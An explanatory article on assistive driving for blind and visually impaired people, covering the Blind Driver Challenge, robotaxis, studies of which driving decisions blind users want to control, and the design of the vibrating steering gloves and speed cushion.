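# Assistive driving for blind and visually impaired people: dividing decisions, reaction time and training

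## What it means for a blind person to drive with an AI system

Assistive driving uses sensors, software and non-visual signals to let blind and visually impaired people take part in driving a car. The sensors and software, together called the driving system, detect the road and its obstacles and work out a safe path. The user is the blind or visually impaired person in the car who makes at least one of the driving decisions. These decisions may range from choosing where to stop to controlling every movement of the steering wheel, and most of the car's design depends on which ones the user makes.

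Blind people have ridden in self-driving cars since the 2010s, and as of late 2026 they can hail one in several American cities. Far fewer have steered and braked a car themselves by following vibrations and sounds. The most complete published measurements of blind people driving come from one project, the Blind Driver Challenge at Virginia Tech, and cover very few drivers.

### Degrees of sight

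Many people who count as blind can see something. US law defines blindness as an acuity of 20/200 or worse in the better eye with glasses on (seeing at 20 feet what a person with standard vision sees at 200), or a field of view no wider than 20 degrees. "Low vision" usually means useful sight that glasses cannot bring up to normal. Some people can only tell light from dark, which doctors call light perception, and some have no light perception. Retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease of the retina, usually destroys peripheral vision first and leaves tunnel vision, while macular degeneration damages central vision.

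For a designer, people with some sight and people with none are different users. Claire Stanley, advocacy director at the American Council of the Blind, told Kagan-Kans (2026) in *Robotaxis could be revolutionary for blind people* that she has "a little bit of vision", enough to notice a rideshare car drive past her without stopping. Someone with that much sight might benefit from a large, high-contrast display, while someone with no light perception needs all information as touch or sound. Remaining sight also varies with glare and darkness, so a cue that a low-vision user can ignore at noon may be the only one that works at night. Deafblind riders may get nothing from a spoken announcement, and the American Foundation for the Blind's *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026) includes a request for redundant channels for them.

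A person's history of sight probably matters too, at least for training. Deborah Kendrick, writing for the American Foundation for the Blind, profiled the two men who trained for the Challenge's public demonstration. Mark Riccobono had been blind since the age of five and had never driven. Anil Lewis had driven before he lost his sight to retinitis pigmentosa, so he already knew how a car responds to steering.

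Blindfolding a sighted person reproduces neither case. Greg Jannaman, who led the Virginia Tech student team in 2008–09, thought the blind drivers did better than blindfolded sighted ones because the sighted drivers were slower to give up their preconceptions. *Blind can take wheel with new vehicle* (2009), the university press release that reports his view, gives no figures from him, and he had a stake in the result. Still, his observation is a reason to be wary of applying results from blindfolded volunteers to blind drivers.

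### The driving loop and the levels of automation

Drivers repeatedly perceive the road, plan a path and act on the wheel and pedals as the scene changes. In a car that a blind person steers, the machine perceives and plans while the human acts, so the machine has to communicate its plan to the driver. *Adaptive and Passive Non-Visual Driver Assistance Technologies for the Blind Driver Challenge* (D'Angio, 2012) adds two steps between planning and acting, which convert the plan into signals and deliver them to the driver. For example, if laser scanners and cameras detect a barrel in the lane, planning software draws a curve around it. Another program converts the curve into a steering angle and a speed, and then into a pattern of vibrations. The system then delivers these vibrations to the driver, who turns the wheel.

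The directions an AI system gives a blind driver have to be exact. Wes Majerus, a blind technology specialist who tested one of the Virginia Tech vehicles, had earlier driven on Nebraska farm roads with his father giving directions from the passenger seat. He pointed out in the 2009 release that when a human guide says "turn left", the driver still doesn't know how far to turn.

The usual vocabulary for dividing the work between person and machine comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. It sorts automation features into six levels according to who continuously operates the controls, who watches the road and responds to what is on it, and who gets the car to safety when something fails. SAE does not grade eyesight, so the last column of the table is an inference from those duties,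 for cars with ordinary windshields and dashboards.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does | Does the person need sight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | At most, warns or briefly intervenes | All the driving | Yes |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Everything else, including supervision | Yes |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and steps in at once when needed | Yes |
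| 3, conditional automation | All the driving, within set conditions | Takes over on request or after an evident failure | Yes, in order to take over |
| 4, high automation | All the driving within set conditions, and its own safe stop | Rides | No |
| 5, full automation | The same, anywhere a human could drive | Rides | No |

A car that gives its driver cues but never moves its own controls fits this scheme badly. SAE International excludes systems that only inform or warn from the taxonomy, so on a literal reading the blind drivers at Virginia Tech were driving at Level 0. Yet their software monitored the road, which is the human's job at Levels 0 to 2. Driving on cues reverses the roles of Level 2, where the car works the controls and the person monitors the road.

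### Passenger, driver on cues, supervisor

A blind person could have any of three roles in a car with a driving system, and these roles require very different amounts of sight.

A passenger in a fully automated car can choose the destination without being its driver, because SAE does not count that choice as part of the driving task. At Level 4, a passenger may also ask the car to come to a safe stop, although the system may delay a request to disengage. Neither action requires sight, provided that the app, the door handles and the emergency call button can be used without it.

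A driver guided by cues steers, accelerates and brakes in response to touch or sound. This role needs no sight either, but it does need special equipment, and the Virginia Tech cars that had it were research vehicles. How much such a driver decides is debatable. An instructional interface gives commands, such as how far to turn the wheel, while an informational interface describes the surroundings and lets the user choose what to do. Dennis Hong, the engineering professor who ran the project, told Kendrick that after the car gives its instruction, how to drive "is then up to you". But she also reports that a driver whose gloves signaled a move to the left did not know exactly why, which left the driver with full control of the car but very little to base a decision on.

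The supervisor lets the car drive and steps in when it goes wrong, and this is the role a blind person is worst placed to fill. A Level 2 supervisor has to notice what the car has missed, without a prompt, which in today's cars means looking out of the window. At Level 3 the car monitors the road itself and issues a takeover request, a signal to resume control within a set time. A blind person could feel or hear that signal, but would then have to drive an ordinary car. A fallback is what the car does by itself when nobody responds in time; SAE International gives stopping in the lane as an example. It limits the harm but does not enable a blind person to supervise the car.

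### The Blind Driver Challenge

The National Federation of the Blind, a membership organization of blind Americans, launched the Challenge on January 30, 2004, through its research arm, the Jernigan Institute. It wanted universities and companies to build a car that a blind person could drive, partly to improve mobility and partly to change what the public thinks blind people can do. Only Virginia Tech took it up, in 2005 by D'Angio's account (the 2009 release implies 2006), and the Federation contributed $3,000. The first team adapted a Cadillac SRX that was meant to steer itself while its blind operator chose the destination and worked the radio. The students then set the project aside to enter the 2007 Urban Challenge, a driverless-car competition run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and came third. When work resumed, the Federation rejected the Cadillac plan because its members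 wanted to do the driving themselves.

So the students started again, with chairs, headphones, vests and gloves that passed driving information to a human. In simulation, and later on a dune buggy, each device worked well alone, but together they overloaded the driver. Majerus became the first blind person to drive the buggy in the summer of 2009, on a closed course (a track or lot without public traffic), with a student beside him monitoring the software. In 2010 the team switched to a Ford Escape hybrid, with vibrating gloves for steering and a vibrating seat for speed. On January 29, 2011, Riccobono drove it around obstacles at the Daytona International Speedway at about 30 miles per hour, with some 400 Federation members in the stands. Kendrick's article dates the Daytona drive to 2010, but D'Angio says work on the Ford began in the summer of that year. D'Angio's dissertation followed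 in May 2012.

There is less work on record after that. Hong's next aim was a tactile display that would let the driver feel a tree on the left or a truck in the opposite lane, and D'Angio also left informational interfaces to future work. Riccobono, who drove at Daytona, was president of the Federation by 2023, when he asked Congress to ban disability discrimination in licensing for highly automated vehicles (Riccobono, 2023). Those vehicles are much more like the Cadillac that the Federation had turned down than the Ford he drove.

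### Blind riders in late 2026

The self-driving vehicle that blind people use today is the robotaxi. Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, chose a blind man, Steve Mahan, as its first outside passenger. Kagan-Kans recounts that Mahan, a former head of the Santa Clara Valley Blind Center, rode on public roads in 2012 with a safety driver (a trained sighted person who can stop the car or take control) and in 2015 without one. Domonoske and Schmitz reported in August, in *Are robotaxis finally here?* (2026), that commercial service had reached only some cities, but the list is growing. Waymo opened its service to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on October 14, according to its *From the road* (2026).

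Washington, DC is not on the list. According to Fischer and Reinstein's *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (2026), the District allows only testing with an operator in the vehicle, but a bill before its council would permit commercial service, with a cap of 200 vehicles per fleet and no paid rides until 2028. Several blind witnesses supported the bill at a hearing on July 13, and their main argument was that rideshare drivers keep refusing their guide dogs. In *AVs in DC?* (2026), a podcast of the American Council of the Blind, Stanley recalled that her first thought in a robotaxi was "there's no driver to say no." Another witness, Olivia Norman, said that Uber and Lyft drivers refuse her around 50% of the time. In an online survey from 2023 and 2024 that Kagan-Kans cites, 73% of ride-hail users with guide dogs reported dropped trips. This suggests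 that the witnesses' trouble is common, although the survey figure is a share of people and Norman's is a share of rides.

Other disabled witnesses were less keen. Some wheelchair users wanted to keep the companies out until they had vehicles that a wheelchair can board. The council has postponed the question until the new year.

The best data on what blind people think of automated cars comes from an American Foundation for the Blind survey of 1,070 people with disabilities and 665 without. Among blind and low-vision respondents, 74% thought developing these cars was important, compared with 41% of sighted people. But only 49% of the blind and low-vision people who had ridden in one found it fully accessible, compared with 75% of riders without disabilities. The 49% is less certain than the survey's size suggests because only some respondents had ridden in one. According to the Foundation's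 testimony, blind and low-vision riders most often complained about trouble finding the car, a lack of audible cues, and unsafe or badly placed drop-offs. These problems occur at the curb, so even a car that drives flawlessly can have them. One rider described repeatedly being "dropped off nowhere near my actual destination."

Some robotaxis no longer have manual controls. The vehicle made by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA (2026), the US auto safety regulator, has exempted Zoox from parts of eight federal safety standards from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028, on condition that the agency authorizes operations step by step as the technology matures. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year. *NHTSA Exempts Zoox for Driver-free & Steering-Wheel-Free Paid Rides* (Walford, 2026) reported that the company planned to charge its first fares in Las Vegas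 in August. Waymo's cars keep their manual controls. Tesla has begun building the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, but in July it had not yet laid out a regulatory path to commercial use.

A Zoox has no steering wheel, which makes no difference to a blind passenger. But it means nobody could steer the car by touch, as Riccobono steered the Ford. A blind person could share in the driving only by making choices, such as when to overtake or where to pull over.

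## Choosing which decisions the user makes

Most of the decisions in a drive don't involve the steering wheel. Someone has to choose a destination and a route, decide whether to pass a slow truck, and find a place to pull over. SAE International's taxonomy separates strategic decisions, such as the destination, from tactical ones like overtaking and from the operational work of steering and braking. A route may allow minutes of thought and a maneuver several seconds, while a steering correction often allows less than one. A designer who wants to share the driving with a blind user can list the decisions from slowest to fastest and ask four questions about each:

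1. How much time does the decision allow?
2. Can the user get the necessary information without sight in that time?
3. Can anyone undo a mistake?
4. Whose preference should count?

### Answering the four questions

The relevant time is the time budget, from the earliest cue the car can give to the last moment when acting still avoids harm. It may be several minutes for a highway exit and about a second for a child who steps off the curb. Some decisions have no deadline. For example, a car can follow a tractor for miles while the user decides whether to pass it, although each gap in the oncoming traffic closes quickly.

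People usually take longer to understand information by touch or sound than by sight. AirPix, an early Virginia Tech device, drew shapes under the user's hand with jets of air, and D'Angio reports that people needed two to five seconds to understand even a simple display. Making a choice takes longer still. In *Autonomous is Not Enough* (2023), Fink, Chen and colleagues seated blind participants inside a half-circle of speakers and asked them to imagine a self-driving car waiting at an intersection. The participants pointed at each road to hear what was along it, then chose the one with a coffee shop. The six who completed the test took 13 to 14 seconds on average. A car at 30 miles per hour covers about 600 feet in that time, so a user can choose the next turn only if the car offers the choice well before the corner.

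Whether a mistake can be undone depends partly on the surroundings. A wrong turn adds a few minutes to the trip, but a bad drop-off is harder to fix because the car may have left before the user discovers where they are. Whether a steering error can be corrected depends on the space around the car. In testing before the Daytona drive, the software treated an 18-foot strip of a 30-foot track as the road and shut the car down whenever the driver left that strip. In *Driving Blind At Daytona* (Brown, 2011), Anil Lewis says the blind drivers asked for the same chance to correct their errors that sighted drivers get. Once they had it, they got better at staying on the road. The team could allow this because the track had extra room, whereas on a public road the same error might put the car in front of a truck.

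The user should decide where to go and, within the law, how fast to get there, because the user bears most of the consequences. But passing with a smaller gap also endangers oncoming drivers, who have not agreed to that risk to save the user time. The driving system therefore has to decide when passing is safe, though the user can decide whether it is worth doing.

If the user cannot get the information needed for a decision in time, the driving system decides. If they can, and a mistake would be easy to reverse, the user decides and the car carries out the decision. If they can but a mistake could hurt someone, the user's choice permits the maneuver, but the driving system may still reject or abort it.

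The car needs a rule for when the user doesn't respond, because the user may agree, be asleep, have missed the announcement or be having a medical emergency. A cautious rule is for the car to take necessary actions without waiting for an answer, and optional ones only if the user approves them.

### Eight decisions, divided

The table applies these rules to a Level 4 car. The entries are design judgments rather than test results, and the times are rough.

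| Decision | Time available | Who proposes | Who may veto | If the user is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Minutes | User | Driving system, if the place is outside its area | The car does not set off |
| Detour around a delay | Half a minute or more | Either | User; driving system, if a road is closed | The car keeps to its route while that route is open |
| Drop-off point | About a minute | Driving system offers a few; user picks one or names another | Driving system, if stopping there is illegal or dangerous | The car stops at the safe spot nearest the door and announces where that is |
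| Cruising speed and following distance | No deadline | User, as a standing preference | Driving system, beyond legal and safe limits | The default setting applies |
| Passing a slow vehicle | No deadline, but each gap lasts seconds | Driving system, when it finds a gap | Either | The car stays behind |
| Pulling over for a break | Tens of seconds | User | Driving system may postpone but not refuse | The car drives on |
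| Stopping because something seems wrong | Seconds | Either | Nobody; driving system picks the place | The car drives on unless it has detected a fault |
| Steering in the lane, and braking for an obstacle | A second or less | Driving system | Nobody in the car | The car steers and brakes |

In the earlier example of the slow tractor, the driving system detects a long gap and a voice offers to pass. The user can answer without seeing the gap, because they only have to judge whether they are in a hurry and whether they mind the maneuver. If they say yes after six seconds, the gap may have shrunk, so the system has to check it again and may have to wait for another one. Once the car is alongside the tractor, dropping back because the user changed their mind could be more dangerous than finishing the pass, so from that point only the driving system should decide which to do.

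In a car driven on cues, the last row changes because silence means that nobody is steering. The car then needs a fallback that can act within the same second.

### Why the Federation refused a self-driving car

The Cadillac that the Federation turned down would have let its blind operator make the decisions in the top row of the table and few others. Hong told Brown that he had expected to adapt his driverless-car work, but the Federation wanted the blind person to "make active decisions" and to control the vehicle.

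Riccobono (2009), in *The NFB Blind Driver Challenge*, gave four goals for the project: to advance nonvisual technology, to teach university researchers about the real problems of blindness, to demonstrate that success does not require vision, and to change how the public sees blind people. These goals had little to do with transport, and he also wrote that blind people could succeed without driving. A car that drove itself would have done little for the last two goals, because spectators would have credited the car rather than the blind person.

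The Federation's aim was stricter than what the project delivered. Riccobono wanted interfaces that would let a blind person make driving decisions "independent of computer technology in the vehicle". Shortly before the Daytona drive, he said in the National Federation of the Blind's *Blind Man to Take to the Road at Daytona International Speedway* that he had never driven "without another person telling me which way to steer". At Daytona, the Ford's computer gave the directions instead, choosing the path for the driver to follow.

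The symbolism reached at least one person. In *From the Backseat to the Driver's Seat*, a National Federation of the Blind article about riding with Waymo, the writer recalls that learning about the Challenge was one of the first things that helped them embrace the Federation's philosophy. But the Federation has since warmed to self-driving cars. According to The Sociable's *National Federation of the Blind president calls on Congress* (2020), Riccobono said that autonomous vehicles could bring "an entire class of people into the realm of driving". The refusal is therefore good evidence of what the Federation wanted to demonstrate in the 2000s, but weak evidence of what blind people want from a car they use every day.

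### What blind people say they want to control

Researchers have since asked blind people that question directly, though mostly about hypothetical cars. For *Understanding the Power of Control in Autonomous Vehicles*, Brewer and Kameswaran (2018) held focus groups with 15 blind and low-vision people, whose average age was 59, to compare a Level 3 car with a fully automated Level 5 car. Seven participants had driven before, and several still drove to some degree despite being legally blind. Participants who had driven preferred the Level 3 car, while those who had never driven preferred the Level 5 car.

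Brewer and Ellison (2020), in *Supporting People with Vision Impairments in Automated Vehicles*, quote from the same discussions. A participant who knew nothing about operating a vehicle said she would have to be in the fully autonomous car. A former driver wanted a way to stop the car if it started moving erratically and other drivers were honking. Another participant thought the Level 3 car would be safer because "you would have a person to take over", apparently assuming that person would be someone else. The facilitator had to correct this misunderstanding in both groups.

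The former drivers' preference is hard to act on as stated, because a Level 3 driver has to be able to take over an ordinary car. But the wish to be able to stop is much easier to meet, because a Level 4 car with a reliable stop request would satisfy it without anyone having to steer.

Fink and colleagues asked about separate decisions, so their results are more useful for filling in a table like the one above. They recruited 23 blind and low-vision people through a center in the Boston area, 13 of them former drivers, and told them to imagine a car that needed no intervention. Participants rated the importance of controlling six things from 1 to 5. Changing the route averaged 4.9 and starting or stopping 4.7. Pulling over ranked next, ahead of speed, following distance and maneuvers such as turning left or right. The difference between changing the route and those last three was statistically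 significant. Every item averaged above 3, though, and one participant wanted control "even just for the sense of it", while admitting they might not always use it.

The participants also described what they would need to know for each decision. For maneuvers, they mentioned obstacles most often. Information about obstacles changes fastest, so maneuvers, which participants cared least about controlling, are among the hardest decisions to inform them about in time.

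Driving experience made no significant difference here, and the former drivers gave slightly lower ratings than the others. The apparent conflict with the earlier focus groups may come from the different questions, since the focus groups compared two kinds of car, while participants here rated control in a car that doesn't need a driver. With 15 people in one study and 23 in the other, either result could also be chance.

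In a second session, 15 of the participants invented hand gestures for 14 commands, such as "turn left" or "pull over". Most pointed or waved the car in the desired direction, as one might direct a human driver. The researchers had expected former drivers to mime a steering wheel or pedals, but only one person did, and that person had never driven. For speeding up and slowing down, most people repeated the motion. The researchers took this as a sign that these commands leave open how much the speed should change.

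In an Australian study, *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) took 16 blind and low-vision people, in six groups, on 50-minute rides in a van that simulated a self-driving car. A human drove it without speaking to them. The participants mostly understood control as having a say in detours, delays and changes of route, and they wanted a continuing exchange with the car rather than one choice at the start. A few wanted more control. One would have preferred to sit in the driver's seat, and another, blind from birth, dreamed of feeling the road through the steering wheel. But all the participants raised safety first, and some mentioned control only after the researchers prompted them. They knew that a person was driving, which may have made them more relaxed about having no part in the driving.

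The same participants disliked information they couldn't act on. One said that hearing about a bicycle behind the car was almost like being mocked, and another asked what such a message was for "unless I have to do something about it". This suggests that the car should give unprompted information mainly when the user has a decision to make, and provide the rest on request.

The larger studies are more informative about attitudes than about the division of decisions. For *Exploring the Needs, Preferences, and Concerns of Persons with Visual Impairments* (2020), Brinkley, Huff and colleagues surveyed 516 blind and visually impaired people and held focus groups with another 38. According to Fink and colleagues' summary, respondents strongly supported fully automated cars and were interested in owning one, but worried that the designs would not be accessible.

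In *An Open Road Evaluation of a Self-Driving Vehicle Human–Machine Interface*, Brinkley, Posadas and colleagues (2019) took 20 visually impaired people onto public roads in a simulated self-driving car. The participants used ATLAS, a prototype interface that spoke to them and responded to their speech. Afterwards they trusted the technology more and feared failures less. This is encouraging for adoption, but a good experience in a simulated self-driving car is not evidence that a real one deserves that trust. People who trust a car more may also be slower to stop it.

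*Give us something to chauffeur it* (Fink, Alsamsam and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 187 rideshare users with visual impairments and found some desire for human control during automated rides. However, under 10% of the sample reported being legally blind, only two people used a white cane, and the most common conditions were astigmatism and nearsightedness, so the survey should have little influence on designs for people who cannot see the road.

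Taken at face value, the studies support letting users choose the route, the stops and the drop-off point. They can't show that blind people don't want to steer, because the participants imagined cars that drove themselves and nobody offered them a working steering wheel.

### What guide dogs and guide robots add

Blind people already share control with guide dogs. The handler keeps track of the route and gives the commands, while the dog finds a clear path around obstacles. Trainers also teach the dog to refuse a command that would lead into danger, such as stepping in front of a car. This is similar to the arrangement in the table, where the user proposes and the driving system may veto for safety reasons.

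Robots make it possible to vary which decisions the user makes. In *Beyond Omakase*, Kamikubo, Kayukawa and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 blind people about moving through crowds, then had 13 walk with an autonomous robot through a busy museum in Japan. ("Omakase" means leaving the choice to someone else.) Participants could follow the robot passively, ask it about the surroundings in "monitor" mode, or give it commands in "boss" mode. They often asked about the surroundings before giving commands, and they preferred the active role in crowds. They also wanted the robot to explain its movements and ask people for help when it needed it.

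Guide robots tend to freeze in crowds when the safety margins around pedestrians block every path, but the user can ask people to move. A blind user in a moving car seldom has an advantage like that. The nearest equivalent is at the curb, where the user may know which hospital entrance they need.

The user's knowledge also helps on familiar routes. In *GuideNav* (2025), researchers steered a robot along participants' usual walks, and the robot then guided the participants along the same routes on its own. One man walked more than 2 kilometers with it. The researchers had noticed tree roots on the path while watching him walk with his guide dog, so they taught the robot to cross them. A car could similarly store a drop-off point after the user has approved it once. The robot was still a poor substitute for a guide dog. A professional trainer who tried it blindfolded scored it 52.5, against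 80 for a dog.

The rest of this evidence is thin. In *Exploring Levels of Control for a Navigation Assistant for Blind Travelers*, nine blind or low-vision people tried a mobility aid called Glide indoors, with either the device or the user directing. They generally found it easy to use, and most trusted it. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026) describes a video study of blind people walking with a guide dog or a remotely operated robot dog. The study concluded that traveler and guide find the way together, rather than the traveler just delegating the task. But according to *Not an Obstacle for Dog, but a Hazard for Human* (2026), guide-robot researchers still give limited attention to movement shared between robot and user, and studies of users' needs have mostly relied on a hidden human operating the robot.

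The preference for asking first and then deciding probably carries over to a car for routes, drop-offs and passing, where the car can wait for an answer. Taking over from the robot in the middle of a movement probably doesn't carry over, because a car moves much faster. Walking pace is about 3 miles per hour, a tenth of the speed at Daytona. Someone who hesitates for five seconds walks about 20 feet and can stop within a step, whereas a car at 30 miles per hour covers 220 feet and then still has to brake. For the same mass, a collision at that speed has a hundred times the energy of one at walking pace. A pedestrian can also test the robot's guidance with a cane or an outstretched hand.

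### If the car knows the right angle, why not let it steer?

Software that tells a driver how far to turn the wheel must already have calculated that amount, so it could send the number to a motor instead. The Ford at Daytona had such a motor, as part of what D'Angio describes as a complete drive-by-wire system that allowed remote control of the whole vehicle. Having the driver turn the wheel adds the time they take to feel the cue and move, plus any error they make. Hong pointed out to Brown that a driverless car responds to a command the same way every time, while even one driver may respond differently from day to day.

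One of D'Angio's two control programs modeled how a particular driver responded to cues, then adjusted the cues to produce the planned response. If a driver regularly turned the wheel too little, for example, the program could signal a larger turn than was needed. This is clever engineering, but it treats the driver as a means of carrying out the program's steering decisions, with errors for the software to correct.

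As a point about safe transport, the objection seems right. Where a car can steer itself reliably, a human relay only makes it worse. The replies to the objection appeal to other things.​

One of them is independence. *Willingness of people who are blind to accept autonomous vehicles* (Bennett, Vijaygopal and Kottasz, 2020) reports a British survey in which three factors influenced blind people's willingness to travel in an automated vehicle: hope for future independence, and misgivings about safety and affordability. So blind people already associate independence with riding. That independence requires a car that goes where they want and stops when they ask, which the options in the upper rows of the table provide without anyone steering.

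Dignity is a better argument for letting blind people steer. Ma and colleagues propose that automated cars should involve blind passengers in strategic choices, spare them intrusive information, build on their existing skills, leave room for pleasure and company, and support traveling with helpers. Passengers can have most of this without steering, but they may not get the pleasure of driving. Sighted people often drive for fun when they could take a train, and they don't have to prove that they drive better than software. If a blind driver following cues were as safe as licensed sighted drivers, it would be unfair to refuse them a license because software could drive more safely.

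The argument depends mostly on that "if", and tests with a few people on closed tracks cannot settle it. Until it is settled, the case for steering by touch is strongest on a closed course, where the people taking the risk have chosen it. Dignity can also be a reason against the arrangement, because a driver who only follows a computer's instructions does the work of driving but makes few of the decisions, which is quite different from what the Federation asked for.

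### Why following instructions is not a safety check

A user who receives only instructions can't catch the machine's mistakes, although catching them is a common reason given for keeping a human in control. If the sensors miss a barrel in the lane, the software plans a straight path and the gloves stay still, as they would on an empty road. The user feels no difference, so they have no basis for acting differently.

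Ignoring occasional cues at random would not help a user who cannot tell which ones are wrong. If one cue in a thousand is wrong, the user will ignore, on average, 999 good cues for every bad one, however often they do it. At Virginia Tech, the computer checked the driver instead, and shut the car down when the driver left the lane.

Blind users can hear a horn, feel a rumble strip, or notice that a familiar route feels wrong, and Ma and colleagues saw passengers recognize where they were from the van's movements and sounds. These cues are a good reason to let users request a stop. But a horn or a rumble strip usually comes after the car has made a mistake, so a safety assessment should not count users as supervisors.

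An informational interface would let the user catch some errors. If a tactile display showed a barrel ahead while the gloves signaled straight on, the user could notice the conflict and brake, given a few seconds. But D'Angio's team planned to run AirPix from the car's own perception system, so a barrel that the sensors missed would also be missing from the display. The user could catch that error only if the display had separate sensors and software, and a car with both sets could compare them itself, faster than the user could.

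## How the car informs a driver who cannot see

At any moment, a driver who follows instructions needs to know only which way and how far to turn the wheel, and whether to speed up or slow down. Making the decisions requires knowing where the road goes, what is on it and how those things are moving, as well as time to think. Interfaces that give instructions are therefore much easier to build than ones that describe the surroundings, and the blind drivers at Virginia Tech steered by instructions.

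According to Braille Monitor's *Why Shouldn't the Blind Drive?* (2010), which reprints a press release about the dune buggy, the students on the project disliked having a "computerized master" tell blind people how to drive. For the Ford, D'Angio reports, the team planned to have the vibrating gloves and seat give instructions while AirPix, the air-jet display, described the surroundings. Only the gloves and seat got as far as driving tests.

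A car can use both approaches, each for the decisions that suit it. It has to give an instruction when a steering correction is due within a second, but when there is a tractor ahead, it can describe the situation and ask the driver whether to pass.

The designer then has to make sure that the user cannot confuse directions with obstacle warnings, because a vibration on the left could mean "turn left" or "there is something on your left", which call for opposite actions. D'Angio describes a 2008 glove for visually impaired wheelchair users that had nine motors on the back of the hand and used them for both purposes. To show an obstacle, it pulsed the motor that pointed toward it. To give a direction, it pulsed the middle motor twice and then an outer one twice. D'Angio thought the glove too coarse to work with more than two obstacles in view. That limit is low even for a wheelchair and would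 make the glove unusable for driving in traffic.

### DriveGrip, one finger at a time

DriveGrip is a pair of half-fingered weightlifting gloves with a small motor over the base of each finger, leaving out the thumbs. Its software repeats one subtraction:

steering error = angle asked for − actual angle

The target steering angle comes from the planned path, and the actual angle comes from a sensor that measures the steering wheel's position. The driver turns the wheel toward the hand that vibrates. Which finger vibrates shows the size of the difference between the two angles, from the index finger for the smallest range to the little finger for the largest.

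Suppose the wheel is straight and the path requires turning it 60 degrees to the left. The little finger of the left hand vibrates, and the driver starts turning. As the error shrinks, the vibration moves to the ring finger, then the middle finger, then the index finger. When it stops, the driver holds the wheel where it is.

Only one motor runs at a time, and it is either on or off, which makes nine possible cues, counting silence. D'Angio kept the number low because finer distinctions would take more thought and tire the driver. Patterns and changes of strength would also become harder to feel as the skin got used to the vibration. The news service Inside Science describes the gloves differently, with more motors vibrating for a sharper turn. Hong was still trying out patterns at the time, including one with all the motors running at once, so the article may describe a version that the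 team later dropped.

D'Angio trained the drivers to read each finger as an amount to turn, but without realizing it they came to treat each finger as a turning speed. They turned fast for the little finger and more slowly for each finger after it. This works well enough, but it leaves a driver's hands still moving when the vibration stops.

### Strict and lenient tolerances

The gloves stay still while the error is below a cutoff, called the tolerance. D'Angio compared a strict tolerance of 0.1 degree with a lenient one of 5 degrees, testing each with two and four active fingers per hand. When the target angle jumped by 60 degrees, the strict four-finger setting made the driver turn 4.8 degrees too far and then go back and forth across the target before settling. With the lenient tolerance, the driver did not overshoot.

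The driver's delay explains the difference. A tolerance of 0.1 degree on either side leaves a silent zone only 0.2 degrees wide. A driver who takes 0.36 seconds to react when the vibration stops will overshoot that zone unless the wheel is turning slower than about 0.6 degrees per second, which is much too slow for driving. The lenient tolerance leaves a zone 10 degrees wide, so the same driver can stop inside it while turning the wheel at up to 28 degrees per second.

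The lenient tolerance has its own cost, which is drift. A wheel that is almost 5 degrees off causes no vibration, so the car follows a slightly wrong curve until the error grows large enough to feel. D'Angio estimated the drift with a standard model of how a car steers. For small angles and short times, it comes to roughly:

sideways drift = (speed² × time² × steering error) ÷ (2 × wheelbase × steering ratio)

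The error is in radians, and the steering ratio is how many degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree at the front wheels. Drift grows with the square of speed, so driving twice as fast produces four times the drift in the same time. With a wheelbase of 2.6 meters and a ratio of 16, both plausible for a car of the Ford's size, a 5-degree error that the driver doesn't feel moves the car 19 centimeters sideways in one second at 30 miles per hour and 89 centimeters at 65. The Ford has about 90 centimeters to spare on each side in a 12-foot lane. D'Angio found that drift stays under 2 centimeters with the strict tolerance, even at 65 miles per hour.

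The tolerance should therefore tighten as the car speeds up. The overshoot that comes with a strict tolerance is also less of a problem at high speed, because a fast car needs only small changes of steering angle. D'Angio gives an example in which vibration starts on the index finger at an error of 8 degrees when the car is standing still, and on the other fingers at 16, 32 and 64 degrees. All four thresholds shrink exponentially with speed. He leaves the best curve to future research.

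Jumps were only one of three kinds of signal that D'Angio asked drivers to follow, and a different setting did best on each.

| Signal to follow | Best setting | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden jump | Two fingers, lenient | Quick, with no overshoot |
| A steadily increasing angle | Two fingers, strict | The first vibration comes sooner, so the driver lags less |
| A sighted driver's recorded steering on an S-shaped course | Four fingers, lenient | About as accurate as four fingers with the strict tolerance, for less effort |

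The last row is the closest to real driving and probably matters most. But the steadily increasing angle, which a driver meets on entering a bend, revealed a flaw in the whole design. DriveGrip signals where the wheel should be now, but not how fast that position is changing. A driver who catches up with the signal feels the vibration stop, holds the wheel still and falls behind again. If the driver gets slightly ahead, the other hand vibrates and the driver turns back, away from the bend the car is entering.

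These comparisons come from one driver, whom D'Angio picked as typical of those he tested. The driver followed each signal ten times with each setting. The trade-off between overshoot and drift should hold for other people because it follows from geometry and human delay, but the ranking of two fingers against four might differ from person to person.

### SpeedStrip and the stop signal

SpeedStrip, a cushion on the driver's seat with motors under the legs and behind the back, signals changes in speed as DriveGrip signals steering. The software subtracts the car's actual speed from the target speed. The area that vibrates, legs or back, shows the driver whether to speed up or slow down, and the position of the vibration within that area shows by how much. D'Angio tested it with two and with four positions per direction.

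Speed is harder to control this way than steering. A driver who feels the signal for "too fast" still has to choose between easing off the accelerator and braking. The cushion also conveys only the difference from the target speed, not the car's actual speed. In the team's simulator, drivers could judge their actual speed only from the position of the pedals, whereas in the Ford they could feel the car accelerate and brake. Practicing with SpeedStrip in a simulator is therefore somewhat different from using it in a car.

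There is evidence that touch can help drivers control their speed when speed is the only thing they have to follow. In the 1960s, an engineer named Fenton built a control stick with a small moving "finger" that pressed on the driver's hand to show the gap to the car in front. According to D'Angio's review, the stick cut variation in that gap by up to 90% in a simulator, and a test in a real car at up to 40 miles per hour gave similar results. However, Fenton's drivers could also see.

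The team had dropped the idea of a vibrating seat and later revived it. A vibrating chair had worked in simulation, but the dune buggy's engine shook so much that nobody could feel the chair's vibrations. The team moved the motors to a vest, where drivers could feel them. The vest also gave drivers more control over their speed than SpeedStrip does. According to Eureka's *Driving blind*, drivers chose any comfortable speed up to a limit, and the vest vibrated only above that limit, to show how hard to brake. Later designs added cues to accelerate, so drivers had to match a set speed instead of just staying under a limit.

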